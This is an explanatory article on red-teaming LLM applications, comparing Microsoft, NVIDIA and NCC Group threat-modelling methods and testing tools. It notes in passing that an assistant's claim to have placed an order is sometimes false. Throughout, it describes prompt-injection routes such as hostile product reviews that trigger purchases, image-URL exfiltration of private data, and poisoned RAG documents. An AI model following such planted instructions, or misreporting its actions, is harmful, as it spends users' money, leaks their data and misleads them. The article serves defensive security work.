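# Securing LLM applications: what red-team engagements found and the frameworks built from them

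## LLM applications, their attackers, and the teams that test them

An LLM application connects a large language model (LLM), a program that generates text, to data, users or other programs. Examples include assistants that summarise a person's email, chatbots that answer staff questions from company documents, and coding agents that edit and run code. These applications handle private data and some can act on it, so companies ask security specialists to attack them and report the weaknesses they find, a practice called red teaming. The AI red teams at Microsoft, the chip maker NVIDIA and the security consultancy NCC Group have written about it at length.

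### How an application is put together

An LLM reads text and computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Software around the model picks one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again until a stopping rule ends the loop. Everything the application gives the model has to be in one stretch of text, the context window, which holds the developer's instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, descriptions of any tools, and any documents the software has fetched.

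A bare model is of limited use. *Practical LLM Security* (Harang, 2024), a talk at the Black Hat security conference by NVIDIA's principal security architect for AI, describes the gaps: the model's knowledge stops at its training data, it keeps no record of a conversation, it is weak at mathematics, and it has no fine-grained control over who may see what it learned in training. Developers fill these gaps with ordinary code. In a plain chatbot, the code stores the conversation and sends it back to the model with every new message. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the code follows a sequence that a programmer fixed in advance: it turns the user's question into a list of numbers, uses them to find the best matches in a store of documents, pastes those matches into the context window, and calls the model for an answer.

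A tool is a function that the surrounding software can run for the model, such as sending an email or querying a database. The model outputs the name of a tool and the values to give it, and the software runs the tool and adds the result to the context window. The model then selects the next step, and this repeats until it selects "finish". An application that works this way is an agent. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, from July 2026, describes an agent that reviews a bug report, writes and tests a fix, pushes the patch and messages a human for review. An agent's next step depends on the text in its context window, and some of that text may come from strangers.

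### Instructions and data in one stream

Harang demonstrates the underlying problem with a harmless request. He asks a model to translate a sentence into German, but the sentence is an instruction to forget about translating and give the square root of 144. He shows three replies. One translates the sentence, as a human translator would, another gives only the answer, 12, and the third translates the sentence and then adds the answer. The model receives the request and the sentence as a single string of tokens, and nothing in that string forces it to treat the sentence only as text to translate.

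Training can reduce the risk of a successful attack. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), the main paper from Microsoft's AI Red Team, says better defences will likely include "instruction hierarchies", which teach a model to rank some sources of instructions above others, but that such measures cannot remove the risk. It advises assuming that an LLM given untrusted input will produce arbitrary output, and that if the input includes private information, the output will too. Harang likewise tells developers to treat the model's output as attacker-controlled. Brauchler's *Analyzing Secure AI Architectures*, written for NCC Group, says more bluntly that there is no secure way to expose a model to untrusted data and still trust its output. Random sampling adds to the risk because an attacker who can keep trying will eventually get even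 an unlikely reply.

Prompt injection is input that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions in place of the developer's or user's. The attacker may type it directly. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts it into content the model will process later, such as a web page, an email or a shared document. Microsoft calls this cross-prompt injection, or XPIA, and NCC Group calls it cross-user prompt injection. Bullwinkel and colleagues illustrate it with an email assistant. A scammer sends a message containing an instruction hidden from the recipient, the recipient asks the assistant to summarise the inbox, and the summary contains a malicious link.

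A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model break its own rules, usually to get content it would otherwise refuse to produce. In an interview for TechTarget's *Nvidia AI security architect discusses top threats to LLMs* (2024), Harang distinguished jailbreaks from indirect injections by who is affected. A jailbreaker gets the response they wanted, whereas an indirect injection lets a third party influence what someone else sees. His slides call jailbreaking "still not a security issue". That seems too simple, because his own findings include users who got around a guardrail and reached potentially sensitive information. A guardrail is a prompt, classifier or second model meant to stop unwanted inputs or outputs, but it works probabilistically and can fail. If a guardrail is the only thing keeping a user from a confidential document, a jailbreak that gets past it causes a data breach.

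### Who counts as an attacker

Harang treats anyone who can get content into the model's prompt as an attacker. For the email assistant, that means the user and everyone who knows the user's address. If the assistant can open links, it also means whoever wrote the linked pages. He considers RAG and tools risky because they greatly increase the number of people who can reach the model.

Attackers can also be colleagues. NVIDIA found several agents that held individual employees' credentials and would respond to any authorised user of the internal network. Microsoft's team also simulates well-meaning users who trigger failures by accident. Most of these accidental failures involve harmful content, but an employee who asks an innocent question and receives someone else's salary data has also found a security flaw.

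### Red teaming and neighbouring kinds of test

NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming* (2025) defines red teaming as systematic testing of AI models, and of systems that contain them, to find vulnerabilities and behaviours that threaten the systems running or using the models. The definition draws on *Summon a demon and bind it*, an interview study of dozens of people who attack LLMs, including security professionals, academics, hobbyists and artists. Leon Derczynski, one of the study's three authors, belongs to NVIDIA's AI Red Team, so NVIDIA is partly citing the work of its own staff.

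For the security of whole applications, a narrower definition of red teaming is more useful. In this sense, red teaming means testing a system by acting as its adversary, and it covers the data, permissions and actions around the model. For the email assistant, it differs from other kinds of test roughly as follows.

| Kind of test | What the tester works on | What counts as a failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
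| Penetration test | Servers, logins, libraries, mail connectors | A software flaw that lets an intruder in |
| Model safety benchmark | The bare model, with a fixed set of prompts | A bad answer, counted towards a score |
| Content testing | What the model writes under pressure | Offensive, dangerous or unauthorised text |
| Application red teaming | The assistant with its mailbox, tools and users | For example, a stranger's email causes the assistant to leak a user's messages |

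Red teaming is hardest to distinguish from penetration testing. Conventionally, a penetration tester looks for exploitable flaws within an agreed scope, while a red team picks a goal, such as stealing certain records, and tries any route that might achieve it. AI red teams do both. In one of Microsoft's published cases, an AI video-processing service used an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a common video library. An attacker could use a crafted file to make the server send requests to internal resources. The flaw didn't involve the language model, and any competent penetration tester might have found it.

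In another Microsoft operation, every stage of the attack relied on the model. The testers used prompt injections to learn which internal functions the application had, used an indirect injection to get the model to generate a script that called them, and then ran the script to extract private user data. A scan for outdated libraries would probably have missed this, and so would a test for offensive content, since none of the text had to be offensive.

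Microsoft and NVIDIA both separate red teaming from benchmarking, for different reasons. NVIDIA argues that a low score on a security benchmark reveals weaknesses, but a perfect score does not show that a model is secure. The developer may have patched the model against the public prompts or trained it on them, and attackers keep inventing new prompts. A red teamer looks for new failures, and one success is enough to establish that a failure is possible. However, a team that finds nothing has not shown that the system is secure, and a single success does not show how often the attack would work. NVIDIA accepts these limits and says that quantifying security is not the goal.

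Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft argue that "AI red teaming is not safety benchmarking". Benchmarks measure harms that have already been defined, but new model capabilities can bring harms that have not. Their example is a scam-call system that the team built from an LLM and off-the-shelf speech software, which is more a matter of misuse than of application security. Their other argument, about context, applies better to application security. One customer might use a model to write fiction, and another might use the same model to summarise patient records. A benchmark run on the bare model would give both applications the same score, although a failure in the second would be far more serious. Running a fixed set of tests against each complete application would answer that objection, but not NVIDIA's point about public prompts. Bullwinkel and colleagues still see value in benchmarks,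 because they take less human effort than red teaming and make models easy to compare, and red-team findings can be used to build new ones.

Content testing is the easiest to confuse with security work because both are called red teaming. NVIDIA distinguishes between the two. Security red teaming tests whether an attack can damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, and needs people with a security background. Content-based red teaming tests whether a model can be made to produce biased, illegal or unauthorised statements, and needs help from ethicists, lawyers or other specialists. Microsoft's team does both, which affects how to interpret its numbers.

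### The three teams and their samples

Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the team ran more than 80 operations on more than 100 generative AI products between 2021 and October 2024. SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products* reports that 45% of the products were apps and features, 24% were models, 16% were plugins and 15% were copilots (Microsoft's word for AI assistants). So about three quarters were models built into larger systems.

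This is the largest sample with a published figure, but not all 100 operations were security assessments of LLM applications. The operations also covered harmful content, increasingly so over the years, and only one of the paper's five detailed case studies, the FFmpeg one, is about security in the sense used here. The paper describes the operation that ended in stolen user data in a single sentence. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) adds evidence from twelve months of engagements against deployed agents, where each engagement was a bounded assessment of one real system. That evidence is more relevant to the security of LLM applications, but the announcement uses phrases such as "very high frequency" for how common each failure was and does not say how many agents the team attacked.

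NVIDIA's team is also in-house. Harang said in 2024 that it had helped test and secure "dozens of LLM systems", and warned that RAG applications were over-represented because the team met them so often. *Practical LLM Security Advice from the NVIDIA AI Red Team* (October 2025) also gives the number of applications as "dozens", all assessed before they reached production. The two counts presumably overlap. The July 2026 article covers "multiple" agents over six months, from simple coding tools to always-on assistants, most of them connected to a chat service. Lynch and Harang list ten team members, including themselves, in *From Prompts to Pwns* (2025). Because the team is small, NVIDIA publications that agree with one another are often the work of much the same people.

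NCC Group works for paying clients. Brauchler writes that its AI red team has attacked and compromised "dozens of distinct AI applications", and *When Guardrails Aren't Enough* (Brauchler, 2025), the summary of a conference talk, also says "dozens". A consultancy can see how a range of companies build applications, whereas an in-house team mostly sees its employer's habits. But NCC Group's sample consists of organisations that chose to buy a test, and neither text identifies them or reports how many had a given flaw.

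NCC Group, Microsoft and NVIDIA all have a commercial interest in this field. NCC Group's is the clearest, because Brauchler advises organisations that simplify his designs to check the result with "trusted security partners", a service his employer provides. In his 2025 summary, he also promises patterns that "completely mitigate" injection attacks, a strong claim from someone whose firm earns money by advising on them. Microsoft sells security software, and Help Net Security's *Microsoft responds to security challenges facing code, AI agents, and models* (2026) lists new Microsoft products for registering agents, isolating them and filtering their prompts. In its July 2026 article, NVIDIA recommends its own sandbox, OpenShell, but also names Docker and virtual machines.

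In-house teams have a further conflict of interest, because a damning report embarrasses their own employer. They also have some leverage that a consultant lacks. NVIDIA, for example, says it postpones a model's release when the model falls short in testing. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and product teams develop the fixes. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) announced an alliance with universities, researchers and regional experts, which could bring more outside scrutiny.

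Some of the advice deserves extra weight because it goes against the interest of the company that publishes it. NVIDIA promotes a guardrail product, NeMo Guardrails, at the end of its article defining red teaming. But its security architect told the Black Hat audience that guardrails are generally less effective as security tools, and that the right way to stop a model from leaking data is to keep the data away from it.

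### What "engagement-derived" means

A recommendation is engagement-derived if it is based on attacks that the people making it carried out on systems. The usual alternative is expert consensus, in which specialists pool their judgement about what could go wrong. In 2020, for instance, Microsoft worked with MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, and 11 other organisations on a shared catalogue of attacks on machine learning (Microsoft, *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents*, 2025). Consensus can cover attacks that nobody has yet tried and systems that no single team has seen. Its weakness is that the resulting list can mix plausible dangers with demonstrated ones.

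Microsoft based the first version of its catalogue of agent failures, from April 2025, mainly on interviews with practitioners and threat modelling across companies, with some early operational experience. For the second version, from June 2026, it drew on a year of red-team engagements. Microsoft says these confirmed some of the earlier predictions, falsified others and revealed failures that nobody had anticipated. The announcement does not list the falsified predictions, which would best show how far expert judgement had gone wrong.

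The evidence under this label varies in strength. When testers break into a system that lacks a control, they show that the weakness is real, but they can only infer that the proposed remedy would work. The evidence for a remedy is stronger when they have tested a system that already has it. In 2026, NVIDIA's testers found that an agent was significantly harder to test when it ignored unauthorised users, and that their attacks were slower and less reliable when the network blocked outside connections.

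## Modelling the threats before testing

Threat modelling means working out who might attack a system, what they could reach and by what route, before anyone starts testing. Nobody can try every possible input to an LLM application, so testers use a threat model to decide where to begin. Microsoft, NCC Group and NVIDIA have each published a method, and these are easiest to compare when used on the same application.

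Suppose an online shop has an LLM assistant. A customer asks which raincoat to buy. The assistant searches the shop's public reviews, looks at the customer's account (name, address, past orders) and replies in a chat window that can display links and images. It can also buy products with the customer's saved card. Like other chatbots, it rereads the stored conversation at each turn. Anyone can open an account and post a review. NCC Group uses similar examples. In his Black Hat slides, Brauchler describes an assistant that recommends a raincoat based on its reviews and then buys it.

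### Microsoft's ontology

Microsoft's AI Red Team describes each attack or failure with five elements: the system; the actor; the tactics, techniques and procedures; the weakness; and the impact. Bullwinkel and colleagues call this a threat model ontology and apply it to each of their five case studies. The table gives two of these cases, the outdated video library described earlier and one in which the actor is an ordinary user of an image generator.

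| Element | Meaning | Video-processing service | Image generator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System | The whole model or application under test | A generative AI application | A text-to-image generator |
| Actor | The person the testers imitate | An adversarial user | An average user |
| Tactics | The broad stages of the attack | Reconnaissance, initial access, privilege escalation | Access to the model |
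| Techniques | The methods the actor uses at each stage | Scanning, then exploiting flaws in a public-facing service | Ordinary requests to the model |
| Procedure | The steps that reproduce the result | Scan the services, send a crafted file, look for internal details in the reply | Ask for pictures of, say, a secretary and a boss without giving their genders |
| Weakness | The flaw that makes it possible | An outsider can make the server contact internal addresses | Model bias |
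| Impact | The harm that follows | Unauthorised privileges | Pictures that may reinforce stereotypes |

For the image generator, the testers sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the genders in the pictures by hand. That case is about content, but the same elements also describe a security failure with no attacker. In the earlier salary example, the actor is the employee, the weakness is a missing permission check and the impact is a data breach. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when a system produces it for an innocent user than when it produces the same content for a malicious one.

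The tactics and techniques suit attackers better than ordinary users. Where possible, Microsoft's testers take them from ATT&CK, a widely used knowledge base of security attacks, and MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), which covers attacks on AI systems. Both of these public catalogues describe adversaries. The paper therefore lists "Defense Evasion" among the tactics for a test in which the testers played chatbot users in distress, although someone who has lost a relative isn't trying to evade anything. The label makes sense only as a description of the testers' role-play. Bullwinkel and colleagues accept that individual frameworks are often too restrictive, and they encourage other teams to treat Microsoft's as a set of separate parts.

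Impact comes last in the ontology, but the paper recommends starting there, because testers who begin with a possible harm are more likely to find a real-world problem. The team asks what the system can do and where people use it, then works backwards from the harms that could result. For the shopping assistant, it might list an unwanted charge and a leak of the customer's address, and look for routes to each. Some routes won't work because the model lacks the necessary capability. A small model that can't read base64, a way of encoding data as text, won't follow instructions written in it, so testing for them is probably a waste of effort. Other capabilities create risk. Larger models in Microsoft's Phi-3 family were generally better at following users' instructions, which may also make them easier to jailbreak.

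Testers who work backwards must still think of the attack routes themselves. One attack may combine several techniques and weaknesses, and the ontology provides places to record them but no procedure for finding them.

### Models as threat actors

NCC Group's method, Models-As-Threat-Actors (MATA), is more mechanical. The analyst takes a diagram of the application, replaces every model in it with an attacker, and asks what that attacker could read or change. NCC Group first published the idea in February 2024 in *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024).

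The argument starts from a generic application. A server holds protected data behind an internal interface. The language model can call that interface, and so can the public-facing part of the application, which takes requests from users and passes some of their text to the model. nccdavid then works through four attacks:

- The attacker uses the model to reach data or functions that the public-facing part would have blocked.
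- The attacker changes what the model tells other users, by planting text in material it will read.
- The attacker poisons the data that developers use to train the model.
- The attacker takes something the model itself can use, such as a password in its instructions, an internal interface or its computing power.

The article concludes that known attacks threaten every asset the model can access. An analyst can therefore assume that the attacker already controls the model, without having to predict the wording of a successful prompt, which is hard. The design is sound if the model can access only what the designer would be willing to give an attacker.

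An analyst can tell from the shopping assistant's design, without writing any prompts, that an attacker who takes the model's place can see the customer's address and past orders, spend money on the saved card, and put any text, link or image on the customer's screen. If the purchase tool accepts an account number from the model, the attacker could also try other customers' numbers.

The method also identifies risky outputs that look too small to matter. One of nccdavid's examples is a model that labels jokes as funny or unfunny, with software around it that rejects any other reply. A user who submits questions instead of jokes could still get one yes-or-no answer at a time, and piece together the model's hidden instructions from enough of them. Single answers may be unreliable, but repeating each question makes the result more reliable. An attacker in the model's place could also send information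 out through the two labels.

Treating every model as hostile can overstate the risk, though. A model that reads only the developer's own text has no attacker behind it, and treating it as hostile anyway makes everything within its reach look equally urgent. NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security*, from February 2025, gives this objection some support. NVIDIA's early work on agents suggested that most of the risk lies in the tools. Without a tool that can take a sensitive or physical action, the main danger from a manipulated model is misinformation, however complicated the workflow. Even a sensitive tool may be fairly low-risk in a simple system that keeps it clearly separate from untrusted input. NVIDIA also said in July 2026 that frontier models had become harder to manipulate, but that attackers with enough time and expertise can still subvert nearly all of them.

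NCC Group has answered the objection in two ways. In the original article, nccdavid says that designers can classify a model as a threat actor without removing it. The article's example is a model that shuts down a factory when it detects a threat to life. A hostile model could leave dangerous machines running or keep stopping production for no reason. The designer can keep the model and add ordinary checks that halt production under conditions known to be dangerous, so the workers' safety doesn't depend on the model's judgement alone.

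The other answer comes from Brauchler's 2025 slides, which give the broad version of the exercise and then add "for more precision, when those models receive untrusted data". This narrower version is better for ranking risks, because the analyst can set aside models that no stranger can influence. However, the factory model could fail disastrously even if it read only the factory's own sensors. An analyst using the narrow version might also miss a model that someone tampered with before the company installed it. It seems sensible to use the broad version to list what could go wrong and the narrow one to decide what to test first. For the shopping assistant, the two versions give the same answer once a review enters the context window.

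### Trusting a model as far as its least trusted input

The narrow version only works if the analyst knows which models receive untrusted data, and at what point. In a conventional application, a logged-in user keeps the same level of trust for the whole session, but a model's level changes between calls because it depends on what is in the context window. NCC Group's *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles* gives the rule that a model is only as trustworthy as the author of its least trusted input. If the context window holds the developer's instructions, the customer's question and some public reviews, the output should be treated as untrusted because strangers wrote the reviews.

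If the inputs to one call have trust levels t₁, t₂, …, tₙ, the output has trust level min(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ). Lynch and Harang use the phrase "Once tainted, always untrusted" for how this applies to a chain of calls. When a second model takes that output as an input, the same rule applies, so trust can fall along the chain but can't rise.

A single scale of trust is a simplification, because a seller and a customer each have permissions that the other lacks, and neither ranks below the other. NCC Group also states the rule in terms of permissions, which handles this better: a model should have only the functions that the author of its least trusted input would be allowed to use. Where authors have different permissions, the safe choice is to give the model only those they all share. If a seller may edit a product listing and a customer may spend their own money, a call that reads text from both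 shouldn't be able to do either.

The rule concerns what a model may do. For secrets, Lynch and Harang write, "If the LLM can see it, the attacker can use it," which is a short version of Microsoft's warning about private input.

Trust-flow tracking applies these rules across the whole diagram. The analyst starts wherever an outsider can write text and marks every component that receives it, directly or through another component. Brauchler's slides include "watchdog" models, which check text for attacks, among the components that untrusted data contaminates. A watchdog has to read hostile text to judge it, so the text can manipulate the watchdog too.

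Tracking the data gets harder the more freely the model chooses its next step. NVIDIA distinguishes four levels of autonomy. At level 0, one request leads to one model call. At level 1, the software makes several calls in a fixed order, so the analyst can trace the data by hand. At level 2, the model chooses between branches at fixed points, and the analyst can still list every path. At level 3, the model can loop, call tools in any order and revise its plan, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of steps. With four tools, ten steps allow 4¹⁰ sequences, or about a million.

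NVIDIA calls tracing "almost intractable" for level 3 systems in general, but still recommends it. Both positions can hold if the tracing happens while the agent is running. Nobody can list all the paths in advance, but software can mark a run as untrusted once the agent has read a review, and from then on block sensitive tools or require new approval. This will also stop some harmless purchases.

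### A source/sink matrix for the shopping assistant

A source/sink matrix records the tracking in a table. Brauchler defines a source as a system that produces input for a model, and a sink as anything that uses the model's output. The analyst lists the sources along one side and the sinks along the other, then writes in each cell what could happen if someone used that source to influence that sink. The aim is to find people who can use a source they control to reach a sink they want.

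In his sample matrix, Brauchler marks a user's own profile "N/A" as a threat to the replies that the same user receives. Where the profile can influence a tool that writes internal settings, he marks the cell as excessive agency, meaning that the model has more power than the person whose text it reads. A cell seems to matter when the sink gives the source's author something they couldn't otherwise get.

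For the shopping assistant, the matrix might look like this.

| Sink | Customer's messages | Account record | Public reviews | Earlier conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text of the reply | Customers can mislead only themselves | Customers see their own data | False or biased advice | False advice from an earlier review |
| Links and images in the chat | Little risk | Supplies private data that could leak | Private data goes to a stranger's server | The same leak, later |
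| Purchase tool | Normal use, provided the tool charges only this customer, at the shop's price | Supplies the card and address | A purchase that the customer didn't request | The same purchase, later |
| Stored conversation | Little risk | Private data stays available to later calls | A hostile instruction stays active after the first reply | The instruction remains |

The clearest risk is that the model, which is authorised to spend the customer's money, may follow instructions from a reviewer who is not. Brauchler demonstrates the same flaw with a weather service. A user asks about the weather, and the service's answer includes a request to buy 100 copies of a book. The assistant also has a purchase tool, so the weather service can try to place the order through it.

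The leak is harder to see because it combines an instruction from the review with data from the account record. If the chat window loads images automatically, the model can write an image URL that includes the customer's home address, and the browser will send that address to whoever runs the image's server. An analyst who judged the account record alone would find nothing wrong with it, since its contents are accurate and belong to the customer. Brauchler warns that a model with sensitive data, untrusted data and a way to write is vulnerable to exfiltration, meaning the theft of data by sending it out of the system. In the shop, the chat window provides the way to write, although the developers probably thought of it only as a display. nccdavid describes a similar attack on Google's Bard chatbot, in which a malicious document made it send the chat history to an outside site through an image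 URL.

An attack can be delayed because the stored conversation is both a source and a sink. Suppose a customer asks for a summary of some reviews, and a hostile review gets an instruction into the summary, with no immediate effect. Two messages later, the customer asks the assistant to order an umbrella. The model rereads the summary, including the instruction, while using its purchase tool for a legitimate reason. A test that starts a new conversation for every attempt would miss this delayed attack. NCC Group says that the output of a model exposed to untrusted text must never be shown to any model that can carry out sensitive operations.

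The account record can also contain text written by strangers. It includes past orders, which list product titles, and in a shop with outside sellers, those sellers write the titles. NCC Group mentions titles, along with reviews, as places where an attacker might hide instructions. The analyst should therefore give titles their own column. More generally, it is safer to divide sources by who can write to them than by which database holds them.

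The remaining cells are less serious. False advice could lead a customer to waste money on a bad raincoat, but this can happen without any security boundary failing. Dishonest reviews already cause the shop the same problem.

### The AI Kill Chain

The matrix shows where hostile text could go, but not the order of an attacker's steps. NVIDIA's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework*, from September 2025, adapts the Cyber Kill Chain, an older model of how intruders operate. It divides an attack into five stages and lists defences for each. A month earlier, Lynch and Harang presented a simpler version with three steps: untrusted input enters the system, something that can be manipulated processes it, and the result goes to a tool. The five-stage version adds the attacker's preparation and what remains after the attack.

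| Stage | The attack on the shop | What a defender can interrupt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recon | The attacker opens an account, asks about the assistant's tools and tests whether reviews affect its answers | Limit access, remove internal details from replies and errors, watch for probing |
| Poison | The attacker posts a review containing instructions for the model | Filter or rephrase text before storing it, watch for unusual contributions |
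| Hijack | The model reads the review and its output starts to serve the attacker | Process untrusted and private data separately, check tool calls against the customer's request, train the model to resist injection |
| Persist | The review stays on the site and the summary stays in the conversation | Filter text before saving it, let users delete stored memories, record where data came from |
| Impact | The shop charges the card, or the browser sends out the customer's address | Require approval for purchases, give tools narrow functions, remove links, stop the browser contacting unknown sites |

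For agents, NVIDIA adds a loop called iterate/pivot. An attacker who controls one step can poison more data, replace the agent's goal, or make the agent fetch new instructions on each pass. Defenders can interrupt the loop by restricting the agent's tools, comparing its plan with the original request, and requiring human approval before it accesses new resources.

The stages needn't happen in this order. A review could trigger a purchase the first time the model reads it, with no need to persist. In NVIDIA's own example, an attacker puts hidden instructions in a post on a developer forum, and an application that answers questions from stored documents copies the post into its database. When another user asks about a related topic, the model gathers the related documents, including internal ones, and the user's browser sends them to the attacker's server. The attack persists without further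 work by the attacker because the post remains in the database, where later questions can set it off again. If the software had processed the forum posts and the internal documents in separate model calls, the hijacked call would have had no internal documents to leak.

A defence that works for one application may not work for another. Limiting access helps a company whose assistant serves only its own staff. A public shop can't keep out attackers who look like customers, and it wants strangers to write reviews, so the recon and poison stages are difficult to stop. It has a better chance of stopping an attack later, when the model issues a purchase request or the browser is about to load an outside image.

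NVIDIA lists defences for each stage without saying how much protection each one gives. For the poison stage, it advises sanitising all data, which means removing or neutralising anything harmful. Brauchler writes in the slides that "Natural language input cannot be sanitized", because the same sentence may be safe in one context and dangerous in another. The two disagree less than these statements suggest, since NVIDIA says in its forum example only that detection tools can complicate an injection and that filtering out hidden characters makes it easier to spot. Neither source offers a filter that a defender could rely on alone. Someone who uses the chain as a checklist could still tick "sanitise" at three stages and leave the purchase tool open to any reviewer.

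### What each method finds and misses

Microsoft's ontology covers the widest range of failures, including those that involve no attacker. Suppose a customer remarks that they need a raincoat and the assistant buys one. In the ontology, the actor is an average customer, the weakness is a purchase tool that runs without confirmation, and the impact is an unwanted charge. An analyst using the matrix above could easily miss this failure because the relevant cell describes normal use. It also does not fit easily into NVIDIA's chain, where every stage begins with an attacker. The ontology works for the outdated video library too. The crafted file exploited ordinary software, so replacing the model with an attacker would not have exposed the flaw. NVIDIA's recon stage might have, because it includes asking which open-source libraries an application uses.

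NCC Group's approach is the most systematic way to find routes by which a stranger could reach something valuable. Two analysts with the same diagram should produce similar matrices, whereas two testers working backwards from an unwanted purchase may think of quite different attacks. However, the analyst can only fill in cells for sources and sinks that someone has listed. Lynch and Harang warn developers that they probably have more tools than they think. Their diagram of inputs, which they label incomplete, includes tool descriptions, tool outputs and memories from other sessions. The outputs they list include content logs and whatever the front end displays.

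In NVIDIA's 2026 assessments of agents, testers found passwords and access tokens in configuration files, command histories and code repositories. A developer who drew a coding agent as a model with a "run tests" tool might have left all of these off the list of sources. An analyst using the broad form of MATA would find them only if they realised that an attacker who can run commands can also read files. Network limits are also easy to omit, because an outbound connection is part of the environment and doesn't appear in a list of tools.

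The kill chain is most useful once a team has found an attack route, because it helps them see how many chances they have to block it. It also draws attention to persistence, which matters for clean-up because cancelling the unwanted order leaves the review and the stored summary in place.

There is little evidence that any of these methods improves testing. Brauchler says that the threat-modelling strategies in his talk "have proven to remediate AI-based risks", but he doesn't say how many flaws they found or how many testers would otherwise have missed. Neither do Bullwinkel and colleagues or NVIDIA. A fair trial would give the same application to several teams, some using a method and some not, and compare their findings.

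All three methods depend on an accurate understanding of the application. nccdavid recommends giving testers the architecture documents, the model's initial instructions, the expected data formats, and details of every system that sends data to the model or uses its output. The article also suggests interviewing the system's architects about attacks that are hard to carry out outside a laboratory, since interviewing costs less than attempting the attacks.

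## Running the tests and counting the results

An engagement begins with an agreement about what the testers may attack. For the shopping assistant, the agreement would name the version under test, the accounts and tools the testers may use, the harms to look for and the systems to leave alone. The shop can permit attacks on its own software, but attacks on the payment system need permission from the company that processes its card payments. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) suggests further questions to settle in advance, including which guardrails are already running, what would count as success and whether someone else could repeat the exercise.

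### From design documents to evidence

The testers then need to learn how the application works. The access to design documents and architects that nccdavid recommends amounts to white-box testing. According to the article, this suits AI systems because their output varies, there is a lot of it to read, replies arrive slowly, and advanced testing tools were lacking in early 2024, when the article appeared. Inside knowledge lets testers cover more of the system for the same money, because they would otherwise spend much of their budget on trial and error.

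It helps testers to ask whether the application fixes its seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. If the seed is fixed, the same input normally produces the same output, so testers need to try each input only once, but an attacker who finds a harmful input can also rely on it. If the seed changes, a single failed attempt is weak evidence that an input is harmless.

White-box testing is the better way to find weaknesses, although it may make an attack look easier than it is, because real attackers don't get the design documents. Attackers can take more time than testers, and nccdavid points out that many models are free to download. Someone who guesses an application's instructions and settings can run a copy and practise without alerting anyone. An owner who wants to know how quickly an outsider would find the weaknesses needs a separate test, in which the testers start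 with no inside information.

Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend prioritizing simple attacks because real attackers are more likely to use them. Much academic work instead uses a model's internal numbers to calculate an input that will produce the desired output. This takes a lot of computing power and usually requires full access to the model, which most commercial systems don't provide. Microsoft's testers often do as well or better by hand. In one operation, a model usually refused harmful requests typed as text but often complied when the same kind of request appeared as words in a picture. A tester of the shopping assistant should likewise try every route into the context window, since a model that resists instructions in the chat may still follow them in a product title.

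Manual testers also look for weaknesses that become serious in combination. In the Microsoft operation described earlier, which ended in stolen user data, the testers wrote the prompt injections by hand, and each step supplied what the next one needed. nccdavid describes a simpler case, in which an application removes forbidden input in the user's browser before sending the rest to the model. An attacker can bypass the browser and send the forbidden input directly, so an ordinary web flaw exposes the model to attack. Specialists testing the website and the model separately might each have rated the flaw they found as minor.

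Testers need evidence that will convince the developers. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that traditional security flaws are usually reproducible, whereas someone who finds a prompt that elicits a harmful reply may not know how likely it is to work again. A useful record therefore includes the steps of the attack, the number of attempts, the model's settings, the full context and every tool call. If an attack causes an assistant to make an unwanted purchase, the best evidence is the order in the shop's database. The assistant's statement that it placed the order is weaker evidence, because such statements are sometimes false.

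### What the tools automate

Microsoft's team once probed products entirely by hand, but this became impractical as the number of products and the range of risks grew. The team now relies heavily on PyRIT, its own open-source framework. A tester gives PyRIT an objective and chooses from its components. Some supply collections of prompts or rewrite a prompt in many forms, such as another encoding. Others run an attack strategy, in which a second model can read the target's replies and adjust its next message. Scoring components then judge whether the replies meet the objective. garak, an open-source scanner from NVIDIA, is similarly divided into probes that produce the inputs, connectors that send them to the target, and detectors that search the replies for signs of failure.

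These tools let testers try far more inputs than they could type, and repeat each one to estimate how often it works. But Bullwinkel and colleagues say that nobody should use automation "with the intention of taking the human out of the loop". People still have to decide which risks matter, design attacks that cross several parts of a system, and recognise harms that nobody has defined yet. They add that judging a chatbot's reply to a bereaved user takes emotional intelligence, and that definitions of harm differ between cultures. For application security, the most important of these reasons is probably that people must design the attacks. PyRIT can vary an injection thousands of times, but a person must first notice that the assistant loads images automatically and that an image address can carry a customer's data.

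### When the scoring model is wrong

Attacks are easiest to score when ordinary software can detect whether they succeeded. For example, a program can test whether a review caused a purchase by checking for a new order. When success depends on the meaning of a reply, the tools often use another model to judge it. Microsoft's testers find that this works well for simple tasks, such as spotting hate speech, but is less reliable in specialised fields, including medicine and cybersecurity. In several operations, they have had to consult experts.

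The usual summary of the judge's decisions is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that it counts as successful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for how a judge's mistakes distort this rate. Let α be the true success rate. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and let FPR, the false positive rate, be the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the measured rate will be

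TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In one example, attacks on two systems both succeed half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's replies correctly, but the measured success rates are 46% for the first system and 60% for the second. These figures imply that the judge recognises 76% of the successful attacks on the first system and counts 16% of the failed ones as successes, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. The second system looks less secure only because the judge makes different mistakes about it.

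False alarms inflate the measured success rate more when attacks rarely succeed. Suppose that 1% of attacks succeed, and that the judge correctly flags 90% of the successes but also flags 5% of the failures as successes. The measured rate will be nearly 6%, and about 85% of the reported successes will be false alarms.

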